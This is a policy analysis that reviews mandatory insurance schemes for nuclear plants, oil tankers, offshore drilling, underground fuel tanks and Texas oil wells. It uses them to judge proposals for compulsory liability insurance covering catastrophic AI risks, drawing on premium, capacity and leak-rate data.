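The table shows the pool's limit for one site. The figures up to 2017 come from Arceneaux and colleagues. The latest increase dates to January 1, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its value in 2019 dollars is calculated with the consumer price index.

| Year of increase | Limit ($ million) | Value in 2019 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
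| 1957 (first limit) | 60 | 546 |
| 1966 | 74 | 584 |
| 1969 | 82 | 571 |
| 1972 | 95 | 581 |
| 1974 | 110 | 570 |
| 1975 | 125 | 594 |
| 1977 | 140 | 591 |
| 1979 | 160 | 563 |
| 1988 | 200 | 432 |
| 2003 | 300 | 417 |
| 2010 | 375 | 440 |
| 2017 | 450 | 469 |
| 2024 | 500 | about 410 |

The limit has fallen by about a quarter in real terms since 1957, when it was $60 million, or about $670 million in 2024 dollars. It kept up with inflation until the late 1970s and then fell far behind. By 2002 the limit was $200 million, worth only about $280 million in 2019 dollars, half the original value. Later increases recovered some of the loss.

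The operators also provide some of this cover themselves through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual they own that reinsures part of the pool's risk. In 2019 it carried 27.1% of each policy, so outside insurers carried about $328 million of the $450 million limit.

The pool's total cover did grow as it insured more sites. It sold its first policy to a reactor operator in 1958, and by 2019 it covered 58 operating sites, with combined limits of about $26 billion. Similarly, five AI developers with separate $500 million policies would have $2.5 billion of combined cover, close to the bottom of Reti and Weil's forecast range of $3–5 billion, but the victims of any one catastrophe could claim against only $500 million.

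Insurers also became more comfortable with the risk. In 1998 the pool's members kept 31.1% of each policy and passed the rest to reinsurers. By 2019 they kept 66%, although there were only 23 members, down from 47 in the liability programme. Over the same period the limit rose from $200 million to $450 million, much faster than prices, and the members supplied about $235 million of the $250 million increase. They took on all of the 2017 increase. In real terms, though, the limit only returned to slightly above its 1988 level. Rispoli (2026), an insurance executive, writes in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* that nuclear cover is still "capacity constrained".

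Premiums have stayed low. In 2025 the average for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the $500 million limit, compared with the 10–14% that Reti and Weil expect for AI bonds. Nuclear insurers can charge so little because they expect large payouts to be very rare and do not need full collateral.

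Operators may get much of the premium back. The pool holds about three-quarters of it in a reserve for ten years, then refunds part of that reserve, depending on the whole industry's claims. It has returned about 62% of the reserve premiums that customers paid from 1957 to 2008. This method suits a risk that nobody can price, because insurers can start with a cautious premium without permanently overcharging customers. An AI insurer could do the same, but developers would have to believe that the insurer would still exist in ten years.

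### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance pool had $140 million of cover. Its adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return what they did not use, and some sent money back. The pool also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the pool had spent about $71 million, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses.

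The pool raised its limit to $160 million that year, and premiums rose only modestly. The new limit did not quite keep up with inflation since 1977, but insurers clearly had not left the market. They also kept selling nuclear cover in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could not find liability insurance at almost any price. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several members left the pool because its policies covered terrorism. The remaining members raised the limit by half in 2003, after the federal government agreed to share terrorism losses.

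Arceneaux and colleagues attribute this stability to the mandate, which gave insurers steady customers. That is plausible, but much of their discussion of insurance comes from the pool itself, which has an interest in keeping the law. The accident was also a fairly mild test, since it used about half of one policy and the pool paid over more than two decades. Nobody knows whether the pool's members would offer another $500 million after losing the first.

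Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, far more than the liability claims. In response, the regulator began requiring operators to insure the cost of stabilising and decontaminating their own sites. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, more than twice the liability limit. The operators' mutual is the only company that sells this cover. The insurers' pool stopped selling property insurance directly to nuclear plants in the late 1990s.

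Nuclear insurance therefore exceeded $1 billion per site under a mandate, but the coverage came from the operators' own mutual, which brings in less outside capital than the size of its policies might suggest.

### How operators came to inspect one another

An accident at one plant can cost every other operator money, first through the second layer and then through the mutual, so operators have a financial reason to care whether other plants are badly run. They can find out through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and share good practice among them.

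Trout notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the mutual's members must belong to the institute. This gives the institute considerable leverage, because operators need on-site insurance to meet the regulator's rules, only the mutual sells it, and the mutual requires them to accept the institute's inspections. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's 1996 history of the institute in which a utility ignored repeated warnings. The institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

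The insurers' pool sends its own engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations. It also adjusts premiums for a reactor's operating record, including radiation releases and regulatory compliance. These adjustments create a limited financial incentive, since even a 20% discount on a $1.1 million premium would save only $220,000 a year. The inspections and the threat of losing cover therefore probably matter more than the price.

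Shared liability only partly explains peer inspection. Congress made operators responsible for one another's accidents in 1975, four years before the industry created the institute. The maximum was then only $5 million per reactor, and operators acted only after an accident. Trout also cites research that credits peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust, and the constant threat of stricter regulation. The insurance rules helped enforce cooperation that operators had other strong reasons to want.

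### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics object that the cap spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Operators pay for at most $16.3 billion of damage, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant risk studies in which the worst accidents would cause off-site economic losses of $6–57 billion. They put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion.

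A rough estimate of the subsidy is the damage above the cap multiplied by the annual chance of such an accident. An accident causing $57 billion in damage would exceed the cap by about $41 billion. The chances below are illustrative.

| Damage from the accident | Annual subsidy per reactor at 1 in 100,000 | Annual subsidy per reactor at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $57 billion | $0.4 million | $4 million |
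| $200 billion | $1.8 million | $18 million |

Across 95 reactors, the subsidy is about $40 million to $1.7 billion a year. Private insurers would charge more than the expected loss, so equivalent coverage would cost more than this. But many operators would go bankrupt long before paying $41 billion, so some of these losses would fall on victims even without a cap. The Fukushima case also overstates the subsidy somewhat, because three reactors released radiation there and the second layer would apply to each reactor separately. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion.

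Supporters reply that the Act guarantees money that victims might otherwise get only after years in court, or not at all, and that it has cost taxpayers little. The first point is strong for accidents within the limit. The second is weaker because no American accident has exceeded the first layer, so the low cost so far is poor evidence of what a rare disaster would cost taxpayers.

The cap helped bring private money into nuclear power, and the industry still regards it as essential for new reactors, but it has not reassured every investor. In July 2026, Japanese lenders were holding up a $40 billion American reactor project because they feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. US officials had assured the lenders, but not in writing, that they would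 not be liable.

### What Trout takes from the nuclear case

Trout wants a similar regime for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, even if it had not been careless, and it would have to buy insurance. Trout argues that the insurance requirement would correct a selection problem in which the developers that succeed may be those that most underestimate the risks. They would have to pay premiums now for risks they might otherwise dismiss.

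Trout's most interesting argument is about competition between insurers. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that imposes strict rules may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Trout expects AI catastrophe insurers to pool their capacity, as nuclear insurers did, which would remove both problems. If he is right, the poor record of cyber insurers may be a bad guide to how a pool would perform. A pool could abuse its monopoly, so Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual.

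Trout's proposed cap is far above anything the nuclear pool has insured. He would set it well above what developers could pay themselves, but suggests that raising it much beyond about $200 billion would reduce their activity without making them more careful. The nuclear pool's $500 million is 0.25% of that amount. Trout would have government schemes cover the risks that private insurers cannot bear, so his proposal does not depend on a private market of that size. But this also means the nuclear precedent supports his case for inspection and clear liability much better than it supports a forecast of billions in private cover for each developer.

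The second layer would be hard to copy because there are so few frontier developers. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion with promises of $158 million each, but five developers would have to promise $3 billion each. Anthropic could pay that from cash on hand, but a smaller company might not be able to. An AI catastrophe could also reduce the value of all five companies just when the payments came due.

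American reactors are also much more alike than AI systems. They follow two basic designs, so insurers can compare each reactor's record with those of the rest of the fleet. These designs change slowly, so experience from ten years ago is still useful when the pool decides how much premium to refund. As of 2026, OpenAI's first GPT model is less than ten years old. An AI insurer would have to rely much more on tests of each new model, because records of earlier models' behaviour could soon be out of date.

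Licensing is the other large difference. A nuclear operator needs a licence to run a plant, so the regulator can enforce the insurance requirement before anyone is exposed to the risk. The regulator also requires safety measures and collects operating data that insurers can use. US developers do not need a comparable licence to train or release a model. An AI mandate would therefore need another means of enforcement, and insurers would have to collect themselves much of the information that nuclear insurers get from the regulator.

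Even nuclear regulation is now changing quickly. Martucci reports in *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (2026) that the regulator has started several dozen rule revisions since a presidential order in May 2025. One proposal would reduce reporting of non-emergency events and give operators more freedom over control-room staffing. If reporting falls, the insurance pool will have to get more of its information from its own inspections, as an AI insurer would have to from the start.

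## Compulsory oil spill cover for tankers

Tanker owners in many countries have had to insure against oil spills since 1975. The United States imposed a stricter rule at the end of 1994, even though the insurers of most tankers refused to give the guarantees it required. New companies provided the guarantees instead, and tankers kept delivering oil. But these companies took on only a small part of the risk, because the existing insurers still paid for spills.

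### How shipowners share large claims

Most shipowners get their liability cover from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. The first opened in 1855, a year after a British law exposed owners to large claims that ordinary insurers did not want (Afroze, 2026). Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. They set safety conditions, and an owner who ignores them may pay more or lose cover. If claims exceed premiums, a club can ask its members for more money. Afroze's paper, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes similar pools for AI.

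The clubs share large claims and buy reinsurance together, so a mutual can bring in a lot of outside capital. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 22/25* (2025) sets out the arrangements for 2026. Suppose a tanker spill costs $500 million. The owner's club pays the first $10 million, all the clubs share the next $90 million, and reinsurance covers the other $400 million. The clubs place part of this reinsurance layer in the open market, and their own captive insurer, Hydra, bears the first $103.6 million of claims on that part each year. If no earlier claim has used any of that deductible, outside reinsurers pay about $296 million, and the clubs and Hydra pay the other $204 million.

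A tanker of 160,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's volume) contributes about $92,000 to the reinsurance in 2026, roughly 0.01% of the $900 million of oil spill cover above the clubs' first $100 million. The same premium also pays for other kinds of claim. By comparison, Reti and Weil expect AI bonds to cost 10–14%. Ship reinsurers can charge so little because they collect from thousands of ships, very few of which have a claim above $100 million in any year.

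The clubs' reinsurance reaches $3.35 billion for most claims, but they cap oil pollution cover at $1 billion, according to *Renewal Update II* (2025) from Skuld, one of the clubs. In the mid-1990s the cap was $500 million, and tanker owners typically bought another $200 million of cover. Since $500 million in 1995 is worth slightly more than $1 billion today, the standard cover for oil spills has not grown in real terms for thirty years. Owners may have little reason to buy more, since most countries limit their liability to much less than $1 billion. A shortage of capital is probably not the reason, because reinsurers cover other shipping claims up to three times as large.

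### The 1969 convention and the importers' fund

Governments adopted an international convention on oil pollution in Brussels in November 1969, two years after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England. It makes a tanker's owner pay for pollution even if nobody was careless, up to a limit that rises with the ship's size. The owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must insure that liability. Victims cannot use the convention to sue the crew, the pilot or the company that chartered the ship (IOPC Funds, 2025), so the liability falls on one policy, as it does with nuclear plants.

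Victims can also claim directly from the insurer, which greatly improves their chances of being paid. A club normally reimburses a shipowner only for damages the owner has already paid, so it may owe nothing if the owner goes bankrupt first. It can also refuse a claim because the owner broke the policy's terms, for instance by sending out an unseaworthy ship. Under the convention, the clubs give up such defences against victims, and they have issued guarantees on that basis since 1975.

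A fund financed by oil importers pays for damage above the owner's limit. Companies contribute if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. Under the current rules, which took effect in 1996, the limit for the largest tankers is about $125 million, and the fund brings the total to about $285 million. If such a tanker causes $200 million of damage, its insurer pays $125 million and the importers pay $75 million. Some countries have joined a further fund that raises the total to about $1 billion.

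Like the nuclear operators' second layer, the fund can collect money after an accident, but from many more companies. Iraq recently became its 123rd member state, according to the IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The scheme can also handle many small claims. After the *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, the fund and the owner's club assessed 38,930 claims and had paid 34,063 of them by November 2025, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. The fund then asked importers for another £5 million.

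Enforcement is still the weak point of the insurance mandate, which dates from 1969. Some tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions sail under false flags, and the IOPC Funds (2026) warn that these tankers endanger the compensation system. If a tanker has no valid insurance and its owner disappears, oil importers may have to pay the owner's share as well as their own. In November 2025, the Funds' director urged governments to check that the insurers named on certificates are genuine, according to the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

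### Why the clubs refused to give American guarantees

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990. The Act kept the convention's method of proving insurance but not its firm limit on liability. A grossly negligent owner can face unlimited liability under the Act, and states may impose unlimited liability of their own.

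The Act required owners to obtain a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard. The owner of a large tanker had to prove it could pay $1,200 per gross ton for oil pollution, plus $300 per ton under an older law on hazardous substances. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the total was $150 million. An owner with several ships had to prove it could pay only the amount for the largest. The Coast Guard could detain a ship that arrived without a certificate, and fines reached $25,000 a day under each law.

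An owner could get the certificate through a guarantor, which had to accept claims directly from victims and give up almost all its policy defences. Richard Hobbie, who ran an insurance syndicate for American barges, told Congress that an insurer might charge $100 or $200 to guarantee a simple deck barge, discover after a spill that it was an oil barge, and still owe up to $10 million.

The clubs had already accepted direct claims under the 1969 convention, and had given the US government similar guarantees under earlier laws. They objected mainly that American courts might now hold a guarantor liable without limit. The Coast Guard called this fear unsubstantiated in its interim rule, *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), because the Act expressly limits what a guarantor can owe. The Coast Guard's reading of the law seems better. Still, a club's members would have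 had to pay if the courts disagreed, so even a small chance of an unlimited claim was serious for them.

The Coast Guard proposed its rule in September 1991 and received more than 300 letters in response. Some owners asked it to accept club membership as proof that they could pay. It refused, because a club could still invoke its defences or owe nothing if the owner went bankrupt. Others wanted Congress to create a compulsory insurance facility for very large spills, which would have needed a new law and possibly public money. In July 1994 the Coast Guard issued the rule largely as proposed. Tankers had to comply by December 28, 1994, tank barges by July 1995 and other ships by the end of 1997.

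Many people in the industry predicted that oil imports would suffer. Twenty-two oil executives asked President Clinton to delay the rule (*Delay Sought for Spill Insurance Rule*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1994). In mid-December the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that 20–25% of the tanker tonnage trading to the United States might still lack certificates at the deadline, putting at least 1.7 million barrels a day at risk (*U.S. Gambling with Oil Supply*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1994).

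The Coast Guard had some grounds for counting on other guarantors to appear. Two new companies had said they were preparing to offer guarantees, and bond insurers had expressed interest. It also noted that shipowners controlled the clubs and could vote to change the clubs' policy if nothing else worked.

### The new guarantors and the risk they took

Large oil companies did not need a guarantor if they could show that they had enough assets in the United States. Mobil did this in September 1994 and received the first certificate. Most independent owners needed a guarantor, and three schemes competed for their business. These details come mainly from the UK P&I Club's circular to members, *US Oil Pollution* (1995), and Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update*.

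| Scheme | Maximum guarantee | Who stood behind it | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreline | $395 million | Centre Re, a Bermuda reinsurer owned by Zurich Insurance | Open |
| First Line | $300 million, possibly more on request | Stockton Re of Bermuda, with reinsurers there and in London | Open |
| OPAClub | About $300 million | Letters of credit from the shipowners' own banks | Abandoned |

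OPAClub failed because it asked owners for too much collateral. According to Garfield's *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub* (1994), each owner had to provide a letter of credit worth ten times the premium, and many could not or would not tie up that much of their bank credit. Shoreline took over the reinsurance OPAClub had arranged and cut its prices.

Owners had a commercial reason to get certified quickly. Garfield reports that by mid-December a certified supertanker could earn about $120,000 more than an uncertified one on a voyage from the Persian Gulf to the United States. The deadline passed without disruption, and in June 1996 Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members had warned of trouble, conceded to Congress that there had been "no train wreck".

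The guarantors had little capital of their own. Shoreline collected $19.6 million in premiums in 1995 and passed all the risk to Centre Re (Mulrenan, 1996, *Shoreline wins no-claims bonus*). Two years later, its total reserve was only $1.66 million. Its guarantee depended almost entirely on the reinsurance, which initially covered up to $600 million for all claims combined.

Even the reinsurers expected to pay very rarely, because both schemes accepted only owners who already belonged to a club. The club would normally pay for a spill, and the guarantor would pay if the club refused. London insurers covered most cases in which a club might invoke a policy defence, but not those in which an owner lost club cover through insolvency. Centre Re would then pay victims, but Shoreline would have to repay it through extra premiums over two years, possibly by charging its members. Centre Re's protection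 against this risk was closer to a loan than to insurance. First Line required each owner to repay anything it spent on that owner's ship.

The mandate brought in much less new capacity than the size of the guarantees suggests, because the clubs already supplied $500 million per ship. The newcomers mostly covered the gap between what a club would pay and what victims were legally entitled to. Frontier AI developers have no comparable cover, so a new AI guarantor would have to bear the whole catastrophe risk. It would probably need far more capital and charge far more.

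### What the certificates cost

The Coast Guard had estimated that certificates would cost $450 million a year in the worst case. Its witness Daniel Sheehan told Congress in 1996 that the actual figure was about $70 million, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997). First Line listed a minimum price of $25,000 per port call and charged for only the first 20 calls each year. At the minimum price, 20 calls cost $500,000, or 0.33% of a $150 million guarantee.

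Shipowners thought the guarantee was a waste of money. They already paid the clubs a surcharge of about $80 million a year for American voyages, and the guarantee cost nearly as much without adding to the sum available for a large spill. John Gallagher, who had managed clean-ups for more than 25 years, testified that the clubs had always paid. He wanted owners to spend the money on training and prevention instead.

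The critics had a point about the price, but the clubs' good record did not prove the guarantee unnecessary. It was meant for cases where an owner went bankrupt or broke the policy's terms. For example, the Coast Guard ordered First Line to pay $300,000 to remove a ship stranded off Honolulu whose owners were missing and believed to be bankrupt, according to The Royal Gazette's *First Line facing new COFR threat*. That sum is tiny compared with the premiums, but a few years without a disaster reveal little about the value of a guarantee against rare ones.

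Smaller companies bore more of the cost. Winthrop Wyman's firm Petrolink, which transferred oil at sea from supertankers to smaller ships, had revenue of about $50 million. Certificates cost it more than $1 million in 1995. One of its main competitors was large enough to certify its own ships, so Petrolink lost business if it raised its prices. An AI mandate could have the same effect if the largest developers could rely on their own assets while smaller ones had to buy cover.

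Prices soon fell. The UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998) recounts that in late 1996 the managers of three clubs helped set up a new guarantor, SIGCo, which replaced First Line. The clubs still refused to sign guarantees themselves, but their managers could now offer them through this separate company. Two more Bermuda schemes followed. Mulrenan's *Shoreline still free of claims* (1998) reports that Shoreline's premiums dropped from $30.6 million to $12.7 million in a year, even though it covered more ships. Based on the tonnage he gives, the price per ton fell by roughly two-thirds.

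This is the best evidence from shipping for the idea that investor confidence makes cover cheaper. Shoreline had received no claims, and its reinsurers had returned part of the premium. But competition also increased sharply in the same period, and Mulrenan attributes the fall in price to the new entrants. Cheaper guarantees did not lead owners to insure larger sums, because the law fixed the amount they needed.

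The market for guarantees grew quickly once the rules were clear. Guarantors opened within six months of the interim rule and had certified more than half the tanker fleet by mid-1996. But that rule came almost four years after the Act, and insurers had little reason to commit capital before they knew what they would have to guarantee.

### Why the certificates cannot take the credit for fewer spills

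Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year worldwide in the 1970s to 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s, according to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, which advises on clean-ups. The steepest fall came before the American certificates existed. It followed the start of compulsory insurance under the 1969 convention, but governments also tightened tanker design rules in those years, and the seaborne oil trade shrank in the early 1980s.

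The certificates were not the only change in the United States at the time. The Oil Pollution Act also required owners to phase in double-hulled tankers from January 1995, which made groundings less likely to puncture cargo tanks. In 1994 the Coast Guard began using foreign ships' safety records to choose which ones to inspect. Sheehan told Congress that companies were maintaining and running their fleets better, but he credited the Act as a whole, and his evidence was mostly inspectors' reports.

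The threat of liability also changed behaviour before anyone needed a new certificate. By 1991 Royal Dutch Shell and some other oil companies had stopped carrying heavy crude to American ports in their own tankers, according to Marine Link's *Tanker Owners Alter Practices To Cope With Risks Under Pollution Act*. Hobbie's syndicate raised its premiums by 600–700% overall to reflect the larger liabilities, whereas First Line's 15% discount for a double hull would have saved a tanker's owner $75,000 on a $500,000 bill. That saving was far less than the millions of dollars a double hull added to the price of a large new ship.

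### Deepwater Horizon

The Oil Pollution Act also requires proof of financial responsibility for offshore drilling, in separate amounts that the Interior Department enforces. In 1996 Congress cut the minimum for wells in federal waters from $150 million to $35 million. An operator whose well could cause a larger spill had to show as much as $150 million.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked for 87 days. The disaster cost BP more than $60 billion before tax, at least 400 times the most that the rules could have required it to show it could pay. BP insured itself, so it had to pay from its own resources. It suspended its dividend, sold assets and agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for victims. It also waived a legal cap of $75 million on its liability for damages other than clean-up costs.

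The victims were fortunate that the operator was one of the world's largest companies. A small driller could have met the same legal requirement, gone bankrupt and left most of the damage unpaid. After the spill, some members of Congress tried to raise the limits, but smaller operators objected that they could not buy that much cover, and the bills failed.

Even a higher requirement might not have made BP buy insurance, since it could have met the requirement with its own assets, as Mobil had done for its tankers. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could do the same under an AI mandate that accepted self-insurance. A law would have to require cover from an outside insurer to create demand from the richest developers.

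## Compulsory cover for underground fuel tanks

Many underground fuel tanks belong to small businesses that, unlike BP after its oil spill, could not pay for a bad leak without insurance. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring tank owners to prove that they could pay for one. Insurance was hard to find, so most states set up cheap public funds that satisfied the federal rule. These funds met most of the demand for cover that the mandate created, and 36 states still have one.

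### A legal tank that insurers would not cover

Until about 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts. A slow leak can reach groundwater and ruin a town's wells. In the early to mid-1990s a small leak typically cost $60,000–$100,000 to clean up. A large one could easily cost more than all the profit a filling station expected to make, as Yin, Kunreuther and White point out in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011).

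EPA set out its final insurance rule in its October 1988 *Preamble to 40 CFR Parts 280 and 281*. Oil companies and filling stations must have $1 million of cover for each leak. Other tank owners, such as airports and car dealers, need only $500,000 if they handle no more than 10,000 gallons a month. The minimum for all leaks together is $1 million for an owner with up to 100 tanks and $2 million for one with more, according to EPA's *Underground Storage Tank Owners and Operators Compliance Assistance Fact Sheet* (2024). The basic $1 million has not changed since 1988, although keeping up with inflation would have raised it to about $2.65 million by 2024.

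EPA also set technical standards, but existing tanks had until December 1993 to get leak detection and until December 1998 to get protection against rust. Insurers often turned down tanks that did not yet meet the standards, so a station could own a legal tank and be unable to insure it. Filling stations and small-business groups protested that many stations would close.

EPA's rule included a procedure for suspending enforcement, and the agency postponed the insurance deadlines for smaller tank owners. The Coast Guard kept to its deadline for tankers, and new guarantors appeared in time. But those guarantors mostly backed shipowners who already had insurance. Many owners of underground tanks had none, and insurers wanted them to replace or upgrade their tanks before insuring them.

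### How the state funds displaced private insurers

A state fund pays for clean-up and for damage to third parties. Owners typically paid a flat fee of about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or rusting steel. A fuel tax of about one cent a gallon supplied most of the fund's money.

Yin and colleagues collected three private insurers' 1997 quotes for typical three-tank stations. The last column compares them with a state fund fee of $300.

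| Tanks installed | Private premium per year | Saving from using the state fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, fibreglass | $825–1,350 | $525–1,050 |
| 1991, coated steel | $1,250–1,500 | $950–1,200 |
| 1985, bare steel with rust protection | $1,500–3,500 | $1,200–3,200 |
| 1975, bare steel without it | $3,800–5,610 (one insurer refused) | $3,500–5,310 |

Every owner was better off with the fund, and those with the worst tanks gained most. Participation was close to 100%. Private insurers could not win even the safest customers, because the fund charged less than leaks were expected to cost and taxpayers made up the difference.

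The flat fee also removed an incentive to replace old tanks early. On paper, the funds required owners to meet the technical standards, but officials enforced this poorly. William Foskett of the EPA explained that fund managers saw paying for clean-ups as "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". Their priority was understandable, since refusing a claim would leave the pollution in the ground, but it meant that an owner who neglected a tank could still expect the state to pay.

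The funds were expensive, and by 2007 eight were insolvent, with $2 billion of unpaid liabilities. State funds have paid about $20 billion for clean-ups since 2002, according to EPA's *State Financial Assurance Funds*, last updated in January 2025. Six states have closed their funds to new leaks but still pay for old ones, and eight have no approved fund. Private cover is evidently available in those 14 states, so the risk was insurable. The other 36 still have funds that were created because of a temporary insurance shortage in the late 1980s.

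A similar fund could undermine an AI mandate. If frontier developers could comply by paying a flat fee to the government, even a law that required billions of dollars of cover might add nothing to private insurance capacity. The backstop Allen proposes would be less harmful because private insurers would pay first. Washington State has tried something similar for fuel tanks. It sells reinsurance to private insurers at below-market prices, and they must pass the discount on to tank owners. Yin and colleagues did not know whether this prevents leaks as well as a fully private market does.

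### What happened when Michigan closed its fund

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan, which needed another $234 million, closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance.

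Yin and colleagues used this difference to test whether private insurance reduces leaks. Their data cover about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. They left out 1995, the year of the change, and calculated the average number of leaks reported per year per 100 sites, including closed sites.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
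| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because of the federal technical standards. Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 percentage points more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across roughly 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 a leak, this saved about $400 million.

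This estimate assumes that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as its neighbour's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois or Indiana, it would have been 3.3–3.5 after 1995. Private insurance would then have prevented about 1,600–2,000 leaks, which is roughly half as many as Yin and colleagues calculate but still about a quarter of the leaks that would otherwise have occurred.

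The study's main weakness is that only one state, Michigan, changed its system. The published margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for other events that might have affected only Michigan. Owners may also have rushed to report old leaks before the fund closed, which would have raised the earlier rate and lowered the later one. Yin and colleagues say that the result doesn't depend on any single year, which limits how much such a rush could explain. They also doubt that owners with private insurance hid more leaks, because the fine was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before buying it.

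Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail*, argue that fines do not deter small owners who can go bankrupt, and that regulators cannot inspect every tank. They found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, though their data covered whole states rather than individual sites.

The premiums are a convincing explanation for the improvement. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them, while doing the work a year earlier added roughly $2,700 to its costs. For new tanks, a second wall cost up to $3,000 extra but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

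Stations in Michigan responded as these prices suggest they would. About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which cut their average number of tanks from 3.6 to 3.1. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan lost no more stations than its neighbours, but the ones it lost had leaked more.

Tank insurers could do this because a tank's age and material are easy to check and are fairly good predictors of leaks. Insurers do not yet have a comparable measure for AI models. Without one, premiums for private AI cover could vary almost as little with risk as a state fund's, and Michigan's experience would be a poor guide to how that cover affects safety.

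### Texas makes every oil and gas producer buy a bond

The Michigan study compares two ways of meeting the same mandate, while *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measures what happened when Texas imposed a stricter mandate. Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug old wells with cement, but a producer with few assets can go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. Texas therefore made producers buy surety bonds, in which an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer leaves pollution or unplugged wells behind. The insurer then tries to recover the money from the producer. Surety bonds have little in common with catastrophe bonds.

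Texas first introduced the requirement in 1991, but producers with a clean record could pay a $100 annual fee instead, and they chose this option in about three-quarters of licence renewals. A 2001 law abolished the option. According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), an earlier version of the research, producers needed $2 of cover per foot of well depth, or a single bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11–99 wells and $250,000 for more. Safe producers typically paid 1–2.5% of the bond's value each year, while risky ones could pay more than 10–15% and might have to provide collateral.

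A $25,000 bond therefore cost a safe producer $250–625 a year and could cost a risky one $3,750. Producers in the smallest fifth had annual revenue below about $27,000, so a $3,750 premium would have taken at least 14% of it.

The rule applied to each producer from its next annual licence renewal, which fell between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar producers that did not yet need one.

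In the year the rule took effect, an extra 5–7% of producers left the industry. The next table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, shows the share of established producers that left each year. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bond rule) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
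| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Fewer producers left in 2003 than before the rule. This may be because some of those that left in 2002 were about to leave anyway, although higher oil prices could also explain the drop.

Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The producers that left had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed, according to the 2015 version. They were also more than twice as likely to face plugging costs that were over double their annual revenue.

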